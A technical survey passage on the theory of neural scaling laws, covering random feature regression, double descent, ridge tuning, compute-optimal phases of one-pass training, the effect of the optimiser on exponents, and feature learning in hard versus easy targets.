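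With unlimited data, the loss is Δ(N), which falls as N^(−a). With unlimited features, it is Δ(D), which falls as D^(−a). These are the two resolution-limited laws, and the data's spectrum determines their exponents. When both are finite, the loss exceeds Δ(N) by Δ(N)·N/(D − N) if D > N, and exceeds Δ(D) by Δ(D)·D/(N − D) if N > D. These gaps shrink as 1/D and 1/N respectively, whatever the spectrum, and are the two variance-limited laws.

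The case N < D follows from ordinary least squares. N features can express only part of the target, and the rest acts like label noise of variance Δ(N). Fitting N weights to D noisy examples adds an error of Δ(N)·N/(D − N), which together with Δ(N) gives the formula above.

Suppose the eigenvalues fall as i^(−1.5), so a = 0.5 and k = 3.76. The formula gives these losses:

| Features N | D = 1,000 | D = 4,000 |
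|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.418 | 0.386 |
| 500 | 0.336 | 0.192 |
| 1,000 | infinite | 0.159 |
| 2,000 | 0.238 | 0.168 |
| 4,000 | 0.159 | infinite |
| 10,000 | 0.132 | 0.099 |
| 20,000 | 0.125 | 0.074 |
| Unlimited | 0.119 | 0.059 |

Quadrupling the data halves the plateau in the last row, since 4^0.5 = 2. At 1,000 examples, doubling the features from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces the gap to the plateau by slightly more than half, from 0.0132 to 0.0063. From 100,000 to 200,000 features, the gap shrinks by a factor of 2.01, so the exponent is very close to 1. A different spectrum would change how much the extra data lowers the plateau, but doubling the features would still roughly halve the gap.

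### Swapping data and features

In the table, the loss is 0.159 both for 1,000 features with 4,000 examples and for 4,000 features with 1,000 examples. Maloney and colleagues traced this symmetry to a duality between features and examples.

The values of all N features on all D examples form an N × D matrix, the product of an N × M matrix of random weights u and an M × D matrix of inputs x. Transposing this product exchanges the roles of u and x. Inverting either an N × N matrix or a D × D matrix gives the same trained output weights. Since u and x are both Gaussian, averaging over the random features is the same calculation as averaging over the training set. This holds even though the inputs have unequal variances and the weights have equal ones, because the two covariance matrices enter the average loss only through their product.

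Zhang (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory*, solved the model for any ridge and found that the symmetry remains. The solution involves a threshold τ. The model mostly learns components with eigenvalues well above τ and mostly misses those well below it. The effective number of learned components is

n = Σ_i λ_i / (λ_i + τ)

and the threshold satisfies

ρ = τ (N − n)(D − n)

Without a ridge, n has to equal N or D, whichever is smaller. A positive ridge keeps it below both. If n₂ is the sum of the squares of the same fractions, Zhang's loss takes the form

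L = NDτ / [ N + D − 2n + (N − n)(D − n)/(n − n₂) ]

Both formulas stay the same when N and D are swapped. Zhang also explained this symmetry term by term. The calculation expands the loss into an infinite series of diagrams, and exchanging features with examples turns each diagram into itself or another in the series.

The duality requires the two resolution-limited exponents to be equal, and Kaplan and colleagues measured roughly equal exponents for language models. But the duality holds only under restrictive conditions. Label noise breaks it because noise belongs to examples and has no counterpart among features. Without a ridge penalty, label noise of variance σ² adds σ²N/(D − N) to the loss when data are plentiful. This term vanishes as D grows. When features are plentiful, the noise adds aσ² + σ²D/(N − D), which never falls below aσ². Zhang expects feature learning to break the duality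 as well.

### Double descent

In the column for 1,000 examples, the loss falls as N grows, rises to infinity at N = D and then falls again. It reaches its first minimum, 0.309, at N = D·a/(1 + a), which is 333 features here. Larger models achieve a lower loss only with more than about 1,630 features.

Near N = D, the table of features is almost square, and some combinations of features barely vary across the training set. To fit the part of the target that the features cannot express, the model puts very large weights on these combinations. The combinations vary more on new inputs, so the large weights produce large prediction errors.

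Atanasov and colleagues separate the loss into the error of the average prediction, called the bias, and the variance from each source of randomness. With unlimited features and a = 0.5, bias makes up two thirds of the loss in their formulas, and variance from the choice of training set makes up the other third. Finite N adds a further term, Δ(D)·D/(N − D). With 1,000 examples, this term is 0.013 at 10,000 features, 0.119 at 2,000 and 1.19 at 1,100. It therefore produces both the 1/N law when N is much larger than D and the peak when N is close to D.

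The divergent part of this term comes from the interaction between the random features and the training set. Averaging predictions over many sets of random features removes the peak, and so does averaging over many independent training sets. Averaging over features is equivalent to using all M coordinates with a larger ridge.

A well-chosen ridge also removes the peak. Zhang calculated the loss for 400 examples and 6,000 hidden coordinates. With the best ridge for each N, the loss fell smoothly towards its plateau as N grew. A ridge 100 times smaller left part of the peak, while one 100 times larger raised the loss at every N. Too small a ridge had little effect on the loss far from N = D.

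Maloney and colleagues had found that simulations with the best ridge roughly followed

L ≈ k · (1/N + 1/D)^a

This is Kaplan and colleagues' joint formula with equal exponents for data and model size. Zhang derived it with a correction factor, which is 1 when a = 1 or when one resource is much scarcer than the other. The factor is 1.09 when a = 0.5 and N = D. In that case, with 1,000 features and 1,000 examples, the best ridge penalty reduces the number of learned components from 1,000 to about 380, which makes the loss 0.184 instead of infinite.

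The correction also affects the approach to the plateau. When N is much larger than D, the simple formula gives a relative gap of a·D/N, but expanding Zhang's formula gives D/N, the same as without a ridge. For a = 0.5, fitting the simple formula would therefore give the right exponent but a coefficient that is wrong by a factor of two.

The best ridge parameter scales roughly as (1/N + 1/D)^(a−1), so it stays constant for a = 1 and rises by a factor of about 1.4 for a = 0.5 when N and D both double. Zhang suggests that a similar rule for real networks would reduce the compute needed to tune regularisation at large scale.

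### Where the spectrum ends

The loss plateaus as the amount of data grows because N features have only N eigenvalues, so more examples cannot reveal further components. The hidden spectrum is also finite, with M eigenvalues. If N and D both exceed M and the labels are noiseless, the loss drops to zero instead of levelling off, because the model can determine every target weight.

With noisy labels, the excess loss beyond this point is σ²M/(D − M), as in least squares with M parameters, and its exponent is 1 for every spectrum. Maloney and colleagues suggest that a sudden, otherwise unexplained change to this exponent could be a sign that D has exceeded the number of hidden coordinates. After the change, the loss would fall faster than before if a is below 1 and more slowly if a is above 1. They saw no sign of such a change in published results for language models.

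M is different from the intrinsic dimension d in the manifold theory. In simulated data, the distance between nearest neighbours shrank roughly as D^(−a/12), so d was about 12/a, and changing M had no visible effect on d. For a = 1, d is about 12, so the manifold theory's estimate of the exponent, 4/d, is about 0.33, but the true exponent is 1. The estimate is a lower limit, and the target here is a linear function, which a linear model can extrapolate far beyond its nearest examples.

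### When random features dominate the error

For generic targets, finite width matters only when N is within reach of D. Smoother targets, whose power is more concentrated in the strong components, behave differently. Suppose that the target's power in component i, c_i², falls as i^(−(1+q)). The term that finite width adds to the loss is then

τ · [ Σ_i c_i² / (λ_i + τ) ] · D/(N − D)

Without a ridge, τ falls as D^(−(1+a)) when features outnumber examples. If q is above 1 + a, the target has a finite norm and the sum in brackets tends to a constant. The whole term then scales as D^(−a)/N. The rest of the loss falls as D^(−q), which is faster, so the randomness of the features eventually dominates however large N is. This happens at about

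D* = N^(1/(q−a))

Without a ridge, the solution of Atanasov and colleagues implies the following regimes, with 2(1 + a) in place of q whenever q is larger.

| Labels | Sizes | Main source of error | Loss scales as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | D below D* and N | Components not yet learned | D^(−q) |
| Noiseless | D between D* and N (only if q > 1 + a) | Random features | D^(−a)/N |
| Noiseless | N well below D | Too few features | N^(−q), or N^(−(1+a)) if q > 1 + a |
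| Very noisy | D well below N | Fitted noise | σ² |
| Very noisy | N well below D | Fitted noise | σ²N/D |

In the second row, more data and more features both reduce the leading part of the loss, and neither produces a plateau. An experimenter who measured a as the data exponent there might mistake it for the resolution-limited exponent, which is q. Averaging over many sets of random features would reveal the difference, because it restores the faster law.

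The first and third rows also show that the duality fails for smooth targets. With a = 1 and q = 4, the loss falls as D^(−4) when data are scarce but only as N^(−2) when features are scarce. Random mixtures represent the strong components imperfectly, and for such a smooth target the resulting error adds more to the loss than the components that are missing entirely.

The crossover can come very early. For a = 1 and a million features, D* is 1,000 examples for q = 3 and fewer for q = 4. But on the real datasets that Cui and colleagues fitted, q was between 0.25 and 0.36, far below 1 + a. For such labels, the model predicts no early crossover, and finite width should matter only once D approaches N.

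Trained networks can nevertheless show the effect. *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, an earlier study by Atanasov and others, compared finite ReLU networks with infinitely wide ones on polynomial targets. The finite networks started to do worse once the number of examples passed a threshold that grew only as about the square root of the width. By this rule, a network 100 times wider can use only 10 times as many examples before its width begins to matter. Averaging several networks, which reduces the variance between random initialisations, delayed this onset, as did stronger feature learning.

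Low-degree polynomials are smooth targets, so the early onset is consistent with the random feature model. In that model, the crossover is at the square root of N when q = a + 2. The comparison is loose because N is the number of parameters in the model, while the measured rule is stated in terms of width. To reproduce the measured rule, the 2022 study used a different random feature model, with as many features as the network had parameters and added feature noise of variance proportional to 1/width.

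The derivations above assume Gaussian variables and large N and D. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (Defilippis, Loureiro and Misiakiewicz, 2024) makes these derivations rigorous by proving a formula for the test error, with explicit error bounds at finite N and D. The formula depends on the features only through their eigenvalues and allows infinitely many components, but the features must satisfy a concentration condition. The paper uses the formula to derive the exponents for power-law spectra and the smallest number of features that achieves the best possible data exponent.

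### Width exponents other than 1

The factor D/(N − D) in the finite-width term assumes that all features are equally strong. Atanasov and colleagues also solved the case where the random weights have a power-law spectrum of their own, so that the k-th strongest feature has a variance proportional to k^(−b). For N much larger than D, the gap to the infinite-width loss then shrinks as

(D/N)^min(1, (1−b)/b), for b < 1

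| Decay of feature strengths, b | Width exponent |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Above 1 | 0 |

The fit relies more on strong features because they need smaller output weights. If each additional feature is much weaker than the ones before, it contributes little to the average and removes little of the randomness. For b above 1, the gap never closes, and the formulas give a limiting loss of b·Δ(D) for a generic target. Features with b = 1.5 therefore leave the loss 50 per cent higher than equally strong features would.

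The width exponent of 1 is therefore universal only within a class of weight distributions. That class includes the usual random initialisation, in which all neurons in a layer have the same distribution.

Depth changes the coefficient instead. If the features pass through several random linear layers with equally strong features in each, every layer of width N_ℓ adds Δ(D)·D/(N_ℓ − D) to the loss. With D = 1,000 examples and a width of 10,000, one layer raises the loss by a ninth and three layers by a third. When the width is much larger than D, the total increase is proportional to depth divided by width, the same ratio that governs the corrections in deep networks. The loss also peaks when D equals the width of the narrowest layer.

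### Does the power law survive a non-linear layer?

The solved model assumes a power-law spectrum for its features. Real features come from non-linear activations, which could change the spectrum or destroy the power law.

Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that the exponent survives one random layer when the inputs are Gaussian and the activation function is a polynomial. If the input eigenvalues fall as j^(−s), with s above 1, and the polynomial has degree p, the feature eigenvalues are proportional to

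( (log(j + 1))^(p−1) / j )^s

for almost all j up to the number of features. For the remaining ones, the exponent is the same but the logarithmic factor is less certain. The theorem also supports treating non-linear features as mixtures of a larger hidden space. A polynomial of degree p can extend the power law from v input coordinates to nearly v^p features, so 1,000 coordinates and a quadratic activation are enough for almost a million.

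The logarithm doesn't change the limiting exponent, but it considerably affects measured exponents. For inputs with s = 1.31 and quadratic or cubic activations, power laws fitted to the feature spectrum had exponents between 1.06 and 1.17. For a generic target, the data exponent is the spectral exponent minus 1, so the fitted values would suggest 0.06 to 0.17 instead of 0.31, a much larger relative error. Halving the loss takes about 9 times as much data with an exponent of 0.31, but 59 times as much with 0.17.

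In numerical tests that went beyond the theorem, spectra also fell at nearly the same rate as the input spectrum for ReLU activations, several non-Gaussian distributions and real CIFAR-10 images. Across the layers of image networks, every spectrum stayed close to a power law, but the exponent changed. It was 1.35 for the input images and between 1.13 and 1.34 in an untrained 20-layer residual network, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers. After training, the last layer's exponent was 1.40 in that network, 1.46 in a simpler convolutional network and 1.53 in a fully connected one. The power law is therefore more robust than its exponent, which depends somewhat on architecture and training.

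### Rare features

A spectrum alone does not determine the data exponent if the inputs are far from Gaussian. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) replaces the Gaussian coordinates with ones that are usually zero. Coordinate j is active with probability j^(−(1+α₁)), and when active it equals ±j^(−(1+α₂)/2). Its variance is the product of the probability and the squared size, so a = α₁ + α₂ + 1. The paper's example is a very rare word that is highly informative when it appears.

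If α₁ is at most 0, the exponents for data and model size both equal a, as in the Gaussian model. If α₁ is above 0, a small model with plentiful data still has exponent a, because it misses the same weak coordinates as before. A large model with little data, however, cannot learn the weight of a coordinate that was never active in its training set. In D examples, typically only the coordinates up to about j = D^(1/(1+α₁)) are active. Adding up the variance of the coordinates beyond that point gives a data exponent of a/(1 + α₁).

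In one example, coordinate j is active with probability 1/j² and equals 1 or −1 when active. The variances fall as 1/j², so a = 1. Gaussian inputs with these variances would have exponents of 1 for both data and model size. Here the size exponent is still 1, but the data exponent is 0.5. Ten thousand examples contain only about 180 different active coordinates, so about 180 features are enough to fit every example exactly. Whether data or model size is the bottleneck therefore depends on how the number of features compares with the number of different active coordinates, rather than with D.

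Brill's model of clusters at the critical density has the same pair of exponents, because its error also comes mainly from what is missing from the training set. In both models, the data exponent depends on how often rare things occur as well as on how much variance they account for.

Sous and Winer found that the difference between the exponents persisted in a non-linear two-layer network trained on sparse inputs. It is less clear whether the same mechanism explains the exponents of language models, because it can only make the data exponent smaller than the model-size exponent. The original Chinchilla fit had that order, with 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size, but the refit reversed it.

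## How do training time and compute change the exponents?

The static solution of the random feature model assumes that training continues until the weights stop changing. Training of large language models stops far earlier, often after one pass through the data, so training time can limit their loss as much as data or model size does. *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan, 2024) solves the same model at every moment of training. As before, N random features mix the components of a kernel whose eigenvalues λ_i fall as i^(−(1+a)), and the target's power c_i² falls as i^(−(1+q)).

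### Strong components first

With unlimited data and features, gradient descent learns each component separately. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate, the error in component i shrinks as e^(−λ_i t), and the loss is

L(t) = Σ_i c_i² e^(−2λ_i t)

Learning component i takes a time of about 1/λ_i, which is i^(1+a). By time t, the model has therefore learned about t^(1/(1+a)) components. The power in the remaining ones gives

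L(t) ∝ t^(−q/(1+a))

The table compares this with the other resources, for q below 1 + a. The last column uses a = 1 and q = 0.15, which Bordelon and colleagues measured for a residual network at initialisation. The task was to tell animate from inanimate objects in CIFAR-5M, a set of several million synthetic images resembling CIFAR-10.

| Limiting resource | Components learned | Exponent of the loss | CIFAR-5M, fixed features |
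|---|---|---|---|
| Data, D | D | q | 0.15 |
| Features, N | N | q | 0.15 |
| Time, t | t^(1/(1+a)) | q/(1+a) | 0.075 |
| Compute, C | C^(1/(2+a)) | q/(2+a) | 0.05 |

In this example, ten times the data lets the model learn ten times as many components, but training for ten times as long lets it learn only 3.2 times as many. When the team trained linearised networks of several widths, the best loss for each compute budget closely followed the predicted C^(−0.05). Networks that could adapt their features improved considerably faster.

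In Bordelon and colleagues' analysis, the data and width exponents can rise to 2(1 + a) for very smooth targets. For width, however, that value accounts only for the bias. Variance from the random features limits the width exponent to 1 + a, as in the static solution.

Many language models train on fresh text at every step, so the amount of data grows in proportion to training time, and a fitted "data exponent" is then a time exponent. With a = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, halving the loss takes 4 times as much data if training on each dataset runs to completion, but 16 times as much in a single pass. For a generic target, the one-pass exponent is a/(1 + a), the same as for kernel regression with a constant ridge, because stopping early, like a ridge, limits how much of the weak components the model learns. All these exponents depend on the data, unlike the exponent of one third that some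 researchers have proposed for the training time of language models.

Repeating data during training also creates a gap between training and test loss. The gap starts out proportional to 1/D and later follows a power of D that depends on the task. When Bordelon and colleagues trained transformers on the same 5 million tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, repeatedly, the wider ones could overfit and end up worse. Kramp and colleagues found that random noise during training can also make the test loss rise again after reaching a minimum. A power law in time describes only the falling part of such a curve.

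### Width early and late in training

Early in training, the gap between the loss of a random feature model of finite width w (equal to N) and that of an infinitely wide one shrinks as 1/w. After long training, the loss instead falls as w^(−q), where q depends on the task.

These are the variance-limited and resolution-limited laws with time in place of data. While the width w is much larger than the number of components learned, training time t limits the loss, and finite width adds a small error that shrinks as 1/w. Width becomes the limit when t reaches about w^(1+a). Bordelon and colleagues simulated a model with a = 0.25 and q = 0.5. At times up to 100, when the model had learned roughly 40 components, the gap between its loss and the infinite-width loss shrank as 1/w. The final loss fell as w^(−0.5).

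They also fitted real networks late in training with a sum of one power of time and one power of width:

| Network and data | Widths | Time exponent | Width exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional residual network, CIFAR-5M | 16 to 1,024 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| Transformer, 100 million tokens of WikiText | 128 to 4,096 | 0.16 | 0.76 |

Both width exponents in Bordelon and colleagues' fits are below 1, as the theory predicts for late training. In terms of parameter count instead of width, they would be about 0.4. But they are too similar to show much dependence on the task, and the two experiments also used different architectures. The time exponents differ more clearly. Bordelon and colleagues checked the 1/w law for early training only in simulations, although Bahri and colleagues had already measured it in small trained networks.

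### Averaging many networks or widening one

If finite width only added random error, averaging the outputs of many small networks would work as well as training one wide network. The dynamical model shows why this fails when data are plentiful. For E averaged models with N features each, the loss at time t is

L = B(N, t) + V(N, t)/(N·E)

B is the bias, the error that remains after averaging infinitely many models, and V sets the size of the variance. The compute needed for a training step is proportional to N·E. With that compute fixed, replacing many small models with one large model leaves the denominator unchanged but reduces B, so the single model does better as long as V does not grow with N.

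Suppose a = 0.5 and the target is generic. With unlimited data and full training, one model with 1,000 features has a loss of 0.119. Averaging ten such models reduces the loss to 0.083, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.079. A single model with 10,000 features reaches 0.038.

Geiger and colleagues found that averaging several moderately wide networks worked better on CIFAR-10 than widening a single network, but the amount of data limited performance in their experiment. In that situation, the number of examples determines most of the bias, so extra width can do little to reduce it. Bordelon and colleagues found that, when all components are equally strong, averaging infinitely many models matches a single infinitely wide model if features outnumber examples, and performs worse otherwise.

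### The best use of a compute budget

A compute budget forces a choice between a larger model and longer training. For one pass through the data, C is proportional to N·D. If the loss has separate terms for the two resources,

L = L_∞ + A·N^(−α_N) + B·D^(−α_D)

then substituting D ∝ C/N and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

α_N · A·N^(−α_N) = α_D · B·D^(−α_D)

At the best split, the two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio as the budget grows. This requires

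N ∝ C^(α_D/(α_N + α_D)) and D ∝ C^(α_N/(α_N + α_D))

and the excess loss falls as C^(−α_C), where

α_C = α_N·α_D / (α_N + α_D)

Equivalently, 1/α_C = 1/α_N + 1/α_D. The compute exponent α_C is therefore smaller than both α_N and α_D, and is half their value if they are equal.

For the Chinchilla law, the exponents α_N = 0.34 for model size and α_D = 0.28 for data give a compute exponent of α_C = 0.15. With ten times the compute, the optimal model is 2.8 times as large and trains on 3.5 times as much data, which removes about 30 per cent of the excess loss. Halving the excess loss takes about 91 times the compute.

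In the random feature model, the exponents q for size and q/(1 + a) for time combine to give an exponent of q/(2 + a) for compute C. The best model size grows as C^(1/(2+a)) and the best training time as C^((1+a)/(2+a)). The steeper the spectrum, the more of any extra compute should go into longer training, because the weak components take longer to learn.

### The phases of one-pass training

This calculation leaves out the noise from using only a few examples at each step. Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, included this noise and found that the compute exponent follows different formulas in different regions, or phases, of a two-dimensional diagram.

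One axis of the diagram, data complexity, describes how quickly the eigenvalues fall. The other, target complexity, describes how much faster the target's power falls than the eigenvalues. The team writes these as α and β, where 2α = 1 + a and 2β = q − a in the notation used here, so a generic target has β = 0. For a above zero, and leaving out the coefficients, the loss after t steps is

L ≈ t^(−q/(1+a)) + N^(−min(q, 1+a)) + N^(−1)·t^(−a/(1+a)) + t^(−(1+2a)/(1+a))

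The first term comes from components not yet learned and the second from the model's limited capacity. The third comes from distortion by the random features, which scatter about 1/N of the strong components' power across the weak ones. The scattered power behaves like a generic target and takes a long time to learn. The last term is noise from stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual method of training on small random batches. This noise is strongest in the first steps, when the errors are large. It adds to the loss in component i in proportion to λ_i², so it fades like a target with q = 1 + 2a.

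The largest terms at the best model size determine the phase:

| Phase | Range | Main limits at the best size | Compute exponent of the loss | Best model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ia | a > 0, q < 1 + a | Capacity | q/(2 + a) | C^(1/(2+a)) |
| II | a > 0, 1 + a < q < 1 + 2a | Distortion | q/(1 + q) | C^((q−a)/(1+q)) |
| III | a > 0, q > 1 + 2a | SGD noise and distortion | (1 + 2a)/(2 + 2a) | C^(1/2) |
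| Ib | a < 0, 0 < q < 1 + a | Capacity | q/2 | C^(1/2) |
| IVa | −0.41 < a < 0, q > 1 + a | SGD noise and capacity | (1 + a)/2 | C^(1/2) |

When a is below zero, the eigenvalues fall so slowly that their sum grows without limit as components are added, and the learning rate has to shrink to keep training stable. Two further phases, Ic and IVb, occur where a is below −0.41 and q is above 1 + a. In these phases, the exponents for the loss and the best size both depend on a and q. For a = −0.45 and q = 2, the loss falls as C^(−0.30) and the best size grows as C^0.63.

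In Phase Ia, it is best to train each model until its capacity stops further progress. In Phases II and III, it is better to stop when distortion starts to dominate and spend any extra compute on a larger model.

In Phases Ib, III and IVa, the best model size grows as the square root of compute for all values of a and q, so this exponent is universal within those phases. The loss exponent is not. In Phase III, for example, it is 0.67 for a = 0.5 and 0.75 for a = 1, so models that follow the same rule for dividing compute can improve at different rates.

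Paquette and colleagues present the square-root law as theoretical support for Chinchilla's equal growth of model size and data. The measured spectra of real datasets weaken this argument. All the datasets that Cui and colleagues fitted have q well below 1 + a, so they fall in Phase Ia. The best model size would then grow as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.45 (at a = 0.2) and 0.27 (at a = 1.7). The CIFAR-5M values are also in Phase Ia and give an exponent of one third. But all these measurements come from kernels with fixed features, and language models may behave differently.

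The team tested the theory on the boundary between Phases II and III, with models of 200 to 12,800 parameters. The measured loss exponent was 0.648, against a predicted 0.643. Two methods of estimating the size exponent gave 0.508 and 0.525, against a predicted 0.5. Elsewhere, the exponents converged much more slowly, and extremely slowly near some boundaries. Some were still changing at the largest sizes the team could reach with a day on one A100 processor.

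### When label noise stays hidden

The targets in this analysis have no label noise. Lin and colleagues (2024) studied noisy labels in *Scaling Laws in Linear Regression*, for one-pass training with a very small learning rate. According to Paquette and colleagues, the resulting scaling law has only the two usual terms, one for time and one for model size, with no separate term for the variance that comes from fitting noisy labels.

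Noise can add variance without changing the exponent of the time term. If the learning rate is small enough by the end of training for noise to average out, fitting m components to D examples adds variance of about σ²m/D. One pass learns at most about D^(1/(1+a)) components, so the variance is at most of order D^(−a/(1+a)). For a generic target, the components not yet learned contribute a loss of the same order, so the noise changes only the term's coefficient.

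If the model has too few features to learn that many components, the variance is σ²N/D, which is smaller than the capacity term N^(−a). In both cases the limited training acts like a ridge. Training to completion on the same examples would remove this regularisation, and the noise would make the error plateau. For targets smoother than generic ones, the variance can also decay more slowly than the other terms and affect the exponent.

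### Changing the optimiser

In Phases III and IV, SGD noise helps set the compute exponent, so a different optimiser (the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a change in the weights) could change it. The learning rate can also change it. Paquette and colleagues calculated that choosing the best learning rate for each compute budget merges Phases IVa and IVb and removes the square-root law there. For a = −0.2 and q = 2, the best model size then grows as C^0.53 and the loss exponent rises from 0.40 to 0.43.

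Preconditioning is a more drastic change that rescales the gradient so that weak components learn faster. If all components learned at the same speed, training time would hardly depend on the spectrum. A model would still need about as many examples as features, so compute would grow at least as fast as N². If processing each example took no more compute than in ordinary gradient descent, the compute exponent could rise from q/(2 + a) to at most q/2.

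Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, measured how the optimiser changes the scaling exponent in random feature regression. Their inputs had eigenvalues proportional to i^(−(1+s)), and they fitted the loss as a power law in the number of features, which ranged from 200 to 5,000. They tested gradient descent, the natural gradient, which fully corrects for the spectrum, and simplified versions of Adam and of Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of an update across directions.

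| s | Gradient descent | Simplified Adam | Simplified Muon | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Ramani and Jain argue that preconditioning changes how the loss depends on model size, not just how fast the model trains. Their experiment does not establish this, because they solved the natural gradient case directly but stopped gradient descent after 2,000 steps. If the features keep the spectrum of the inputs, gradient descent can learn only about 55 components in that time for s = 1 and 14 for s = 2, so adding features to a model that already has hundreds helps little. With enough steps, gradient descent would reach nearly the same least-squares solution as the direct solve. The measured difference is real for a fixed number of steps, but it probably reflects limited training time.

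### Common and rare words

The optimiser matters, for example, when modelling text. By Zipf's law, the frequency of the i-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/i. Kunstner and Bach (2025) compared two optimisers on a bigram model, a table of word-pair probabilities, with word frequencies proportional to the more general i^(−z). *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) summarises their results and extends the analysis to models of limited width.

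Gradient descent learns each word's row at a speed proportional to the word's frequency, and the row's share of the loss is also proportional to that frequency. The frequencies therefore act as the eigenvalues for a generic target, with 1 + a = z. For z above 1, the excess loss falls as T^(−(1−1/z)), where T is the number of steps, as Kunstner and Bach derived.

At z = 1 the power law disappears. With a vocabulary of V words, gradient descent has learned roughly the T most common words after T steps, which leaves a fraction 1 − log T/log V of the initial excess. For 50,000 words, reducing the excess to a tenth of its initial value takes about 17,000 steps.

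Sign descent, a simplified stand-in for Adam, moves every weight by the same amount, using only the sign of the slope. It therefore fits the rows for rare words as quickly as those for common ones. To finish in T steps, it needs a step size of about 1/T of the largest probability in the table. The weights keep oscillating by about this amount, which leaves a fraction of roughly V/T² of the initial excess. By this rough estimate, the same tenfold reduction takes about 700 steps. The number of steps grows as √V, whereas for gradient descent it grows almost in proportion to V.

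This comparison also casts doubt on Ramani and Jain's prediction that preconditioning should make little difference as s approaches zero. The eigenvalues in that limit still fall as 1/i, as they do in the bigram model at z = 1, although Ramani and Jain call the spectrum flat.

Enoch and Dohmatob calculated the best possible fit at each width, so their result does not depend on the optimiser. They gave every word a fixed random vector of N numbers and trained only the weights that act on these vectors. With enough data, the excess loss falls as N^(−(z−1)) for z above 1. At z = 1 it is proportional to log(V/N)/log V, so half the initial excess remains at width N = √V.

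The same word frequencies therefore give a width exponent of z − 1 and a smaller time exponent of (z − 1)/z under gradient descent. Both exponents are zero at z = 1, and real text is close to that value. The fitted z was 0.935 for WikiText-2 and 0.944 for OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages. The calculated curves closely matched the losses of bigram models fitted to samples of both datasets.

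### Optimisers for large models

For language models, it is still unclear whether a better optimiser changes the exponent or only the coefficient. If only the coefficient changes, the optimiser saves the same fraction of the compute needed to reach a given excess loss at every scale, whereas a larger exponent saves a greater fraction as models grow. Ramani and Jain report that in one earlier comparison, Muon's advantage over AdamW, a standard version of Adam, shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters.

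Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, also found diminishing gains for Muon in transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Their own optimiser, ADANA, did not show this pattern. Most optimisers use momentum, which averages recent gradients over a fixed number of steps. In simple models with small batches, this does little more than raise the learning rate. ADANA instead averages over a fixed fraction of the training run and damps the result to keep noise from building up.

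With the best damping Ferbach and colleagues tried, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much compute as ADANA to reach the same loss, and ADANA's advantage grew with model size. With weaker damping, the advantage shrank at larger scales. They fitted the curves with two powers of compute and a shared limit, so the growing advantage does not correspond directly to a change in a single exponent.

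## Does feature learning change the exponent?

In a lazily trained network, a fixed kernel determines which components are strong, regardless of the optimiser. A network that learns features can change the kernel. Whether this improves the exponent or only the coefficient depends on the target and on which resource is scarce.

### Easy and hard targets

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended their dynamical random feature model to train the features too. The initial kernel's eigenvalues λ_i fall as i^(−(1+a)) and the target's power c_i² falls as i^(−(1+q)), as before. A target is easy if its norm under the initial kernel, the sum of c_i²/λ_i, is finite (q above 1 + a), and hard if the norm is infinite (q below 1 + a). Every dataset that Cui and colleagues fitted is hard in this sense, and so is every generic target.

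The lazy model has frozen random features and one trained layer. The new model adds a second trained layer between the features and the original trained layer. The added layer learns at a relative speed g, and setting g = 0 recovers the lazy model. It can recombine the N random features but cannot create new ones. If it could, a model with a single feature could fit the target exactly, and the loss would not depend on N.

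For easy targets, learning features lowers the loss but leaves every exponent the same. For hard targets, the exponents are as follows, with a = 1 and q = 0.15 for CIFAR-5M:

| Limiting resource | Fixed features | Learned features | CIFAR-5M, fixed | CIFAR-5M, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | q/(1 + a) | 2q/(1 + a + q) | 0.075 | 0.14 |
| Compute | q/(2 + a) | 2q/(3 + a + q) | 0.05 | 0.07 |
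| Features, N | q | q | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Data, D, reused until training converges | q | q | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The time exponent at most doubles, and it comes closest to doubling for the hardest targets. Using the CIFAR-5M values, halving the loss takes about 10,000 times as much training with fixed features but about 140 times as much with learned features.

Faster training also makes the compute-optimal model size grow with compute C as C^(2/(3+a+q)) instead of C^(1/(2+a)). For the datasets of Cui and colleagues, this raises the exponent from 0.27–0.45 to 0.40–0.56. The new range includes the 0.5 of Chinchilla's square-root rule, but the exponent still depends on the data.

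### Why only hard targets gain

Training changes the kernel in two ways. It strengthens the direction of the target itself, and it multiplies all the eigenvalues by a common factor M(t). The common factor matters more in the long run. It grows at a rate roughly proportional to g times the remaining loss, so if the loss falls as t^(−χ), then

M(t) ≈ 1 + g ∫ s^(−χ) ds

with the integral running up to time t. The error in component i shrinks as e^(−λ_i T), where T is the integral of M over time. T therefore acts as a longer training time.

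If χ is above 1, the integral converges and M levels off. Training is then faster by a constant factor, which improves only the coefficient. If χ is below 1, M keeps growing as t^(1−χ), and T grows as t^(2−χ). With b = q/(1 + a) for the lazy time exponent, the loss falls as T^(−b), and so χ has to satisfy

χ = b(2 − χ), which gives χ = 2b/(1 + b)

This value is below 1 exactly when b is below 1, which is the condition for a hard target. The target's norm limits how much M can grow in total. A hard target has no finite norm, so M never stops growing.

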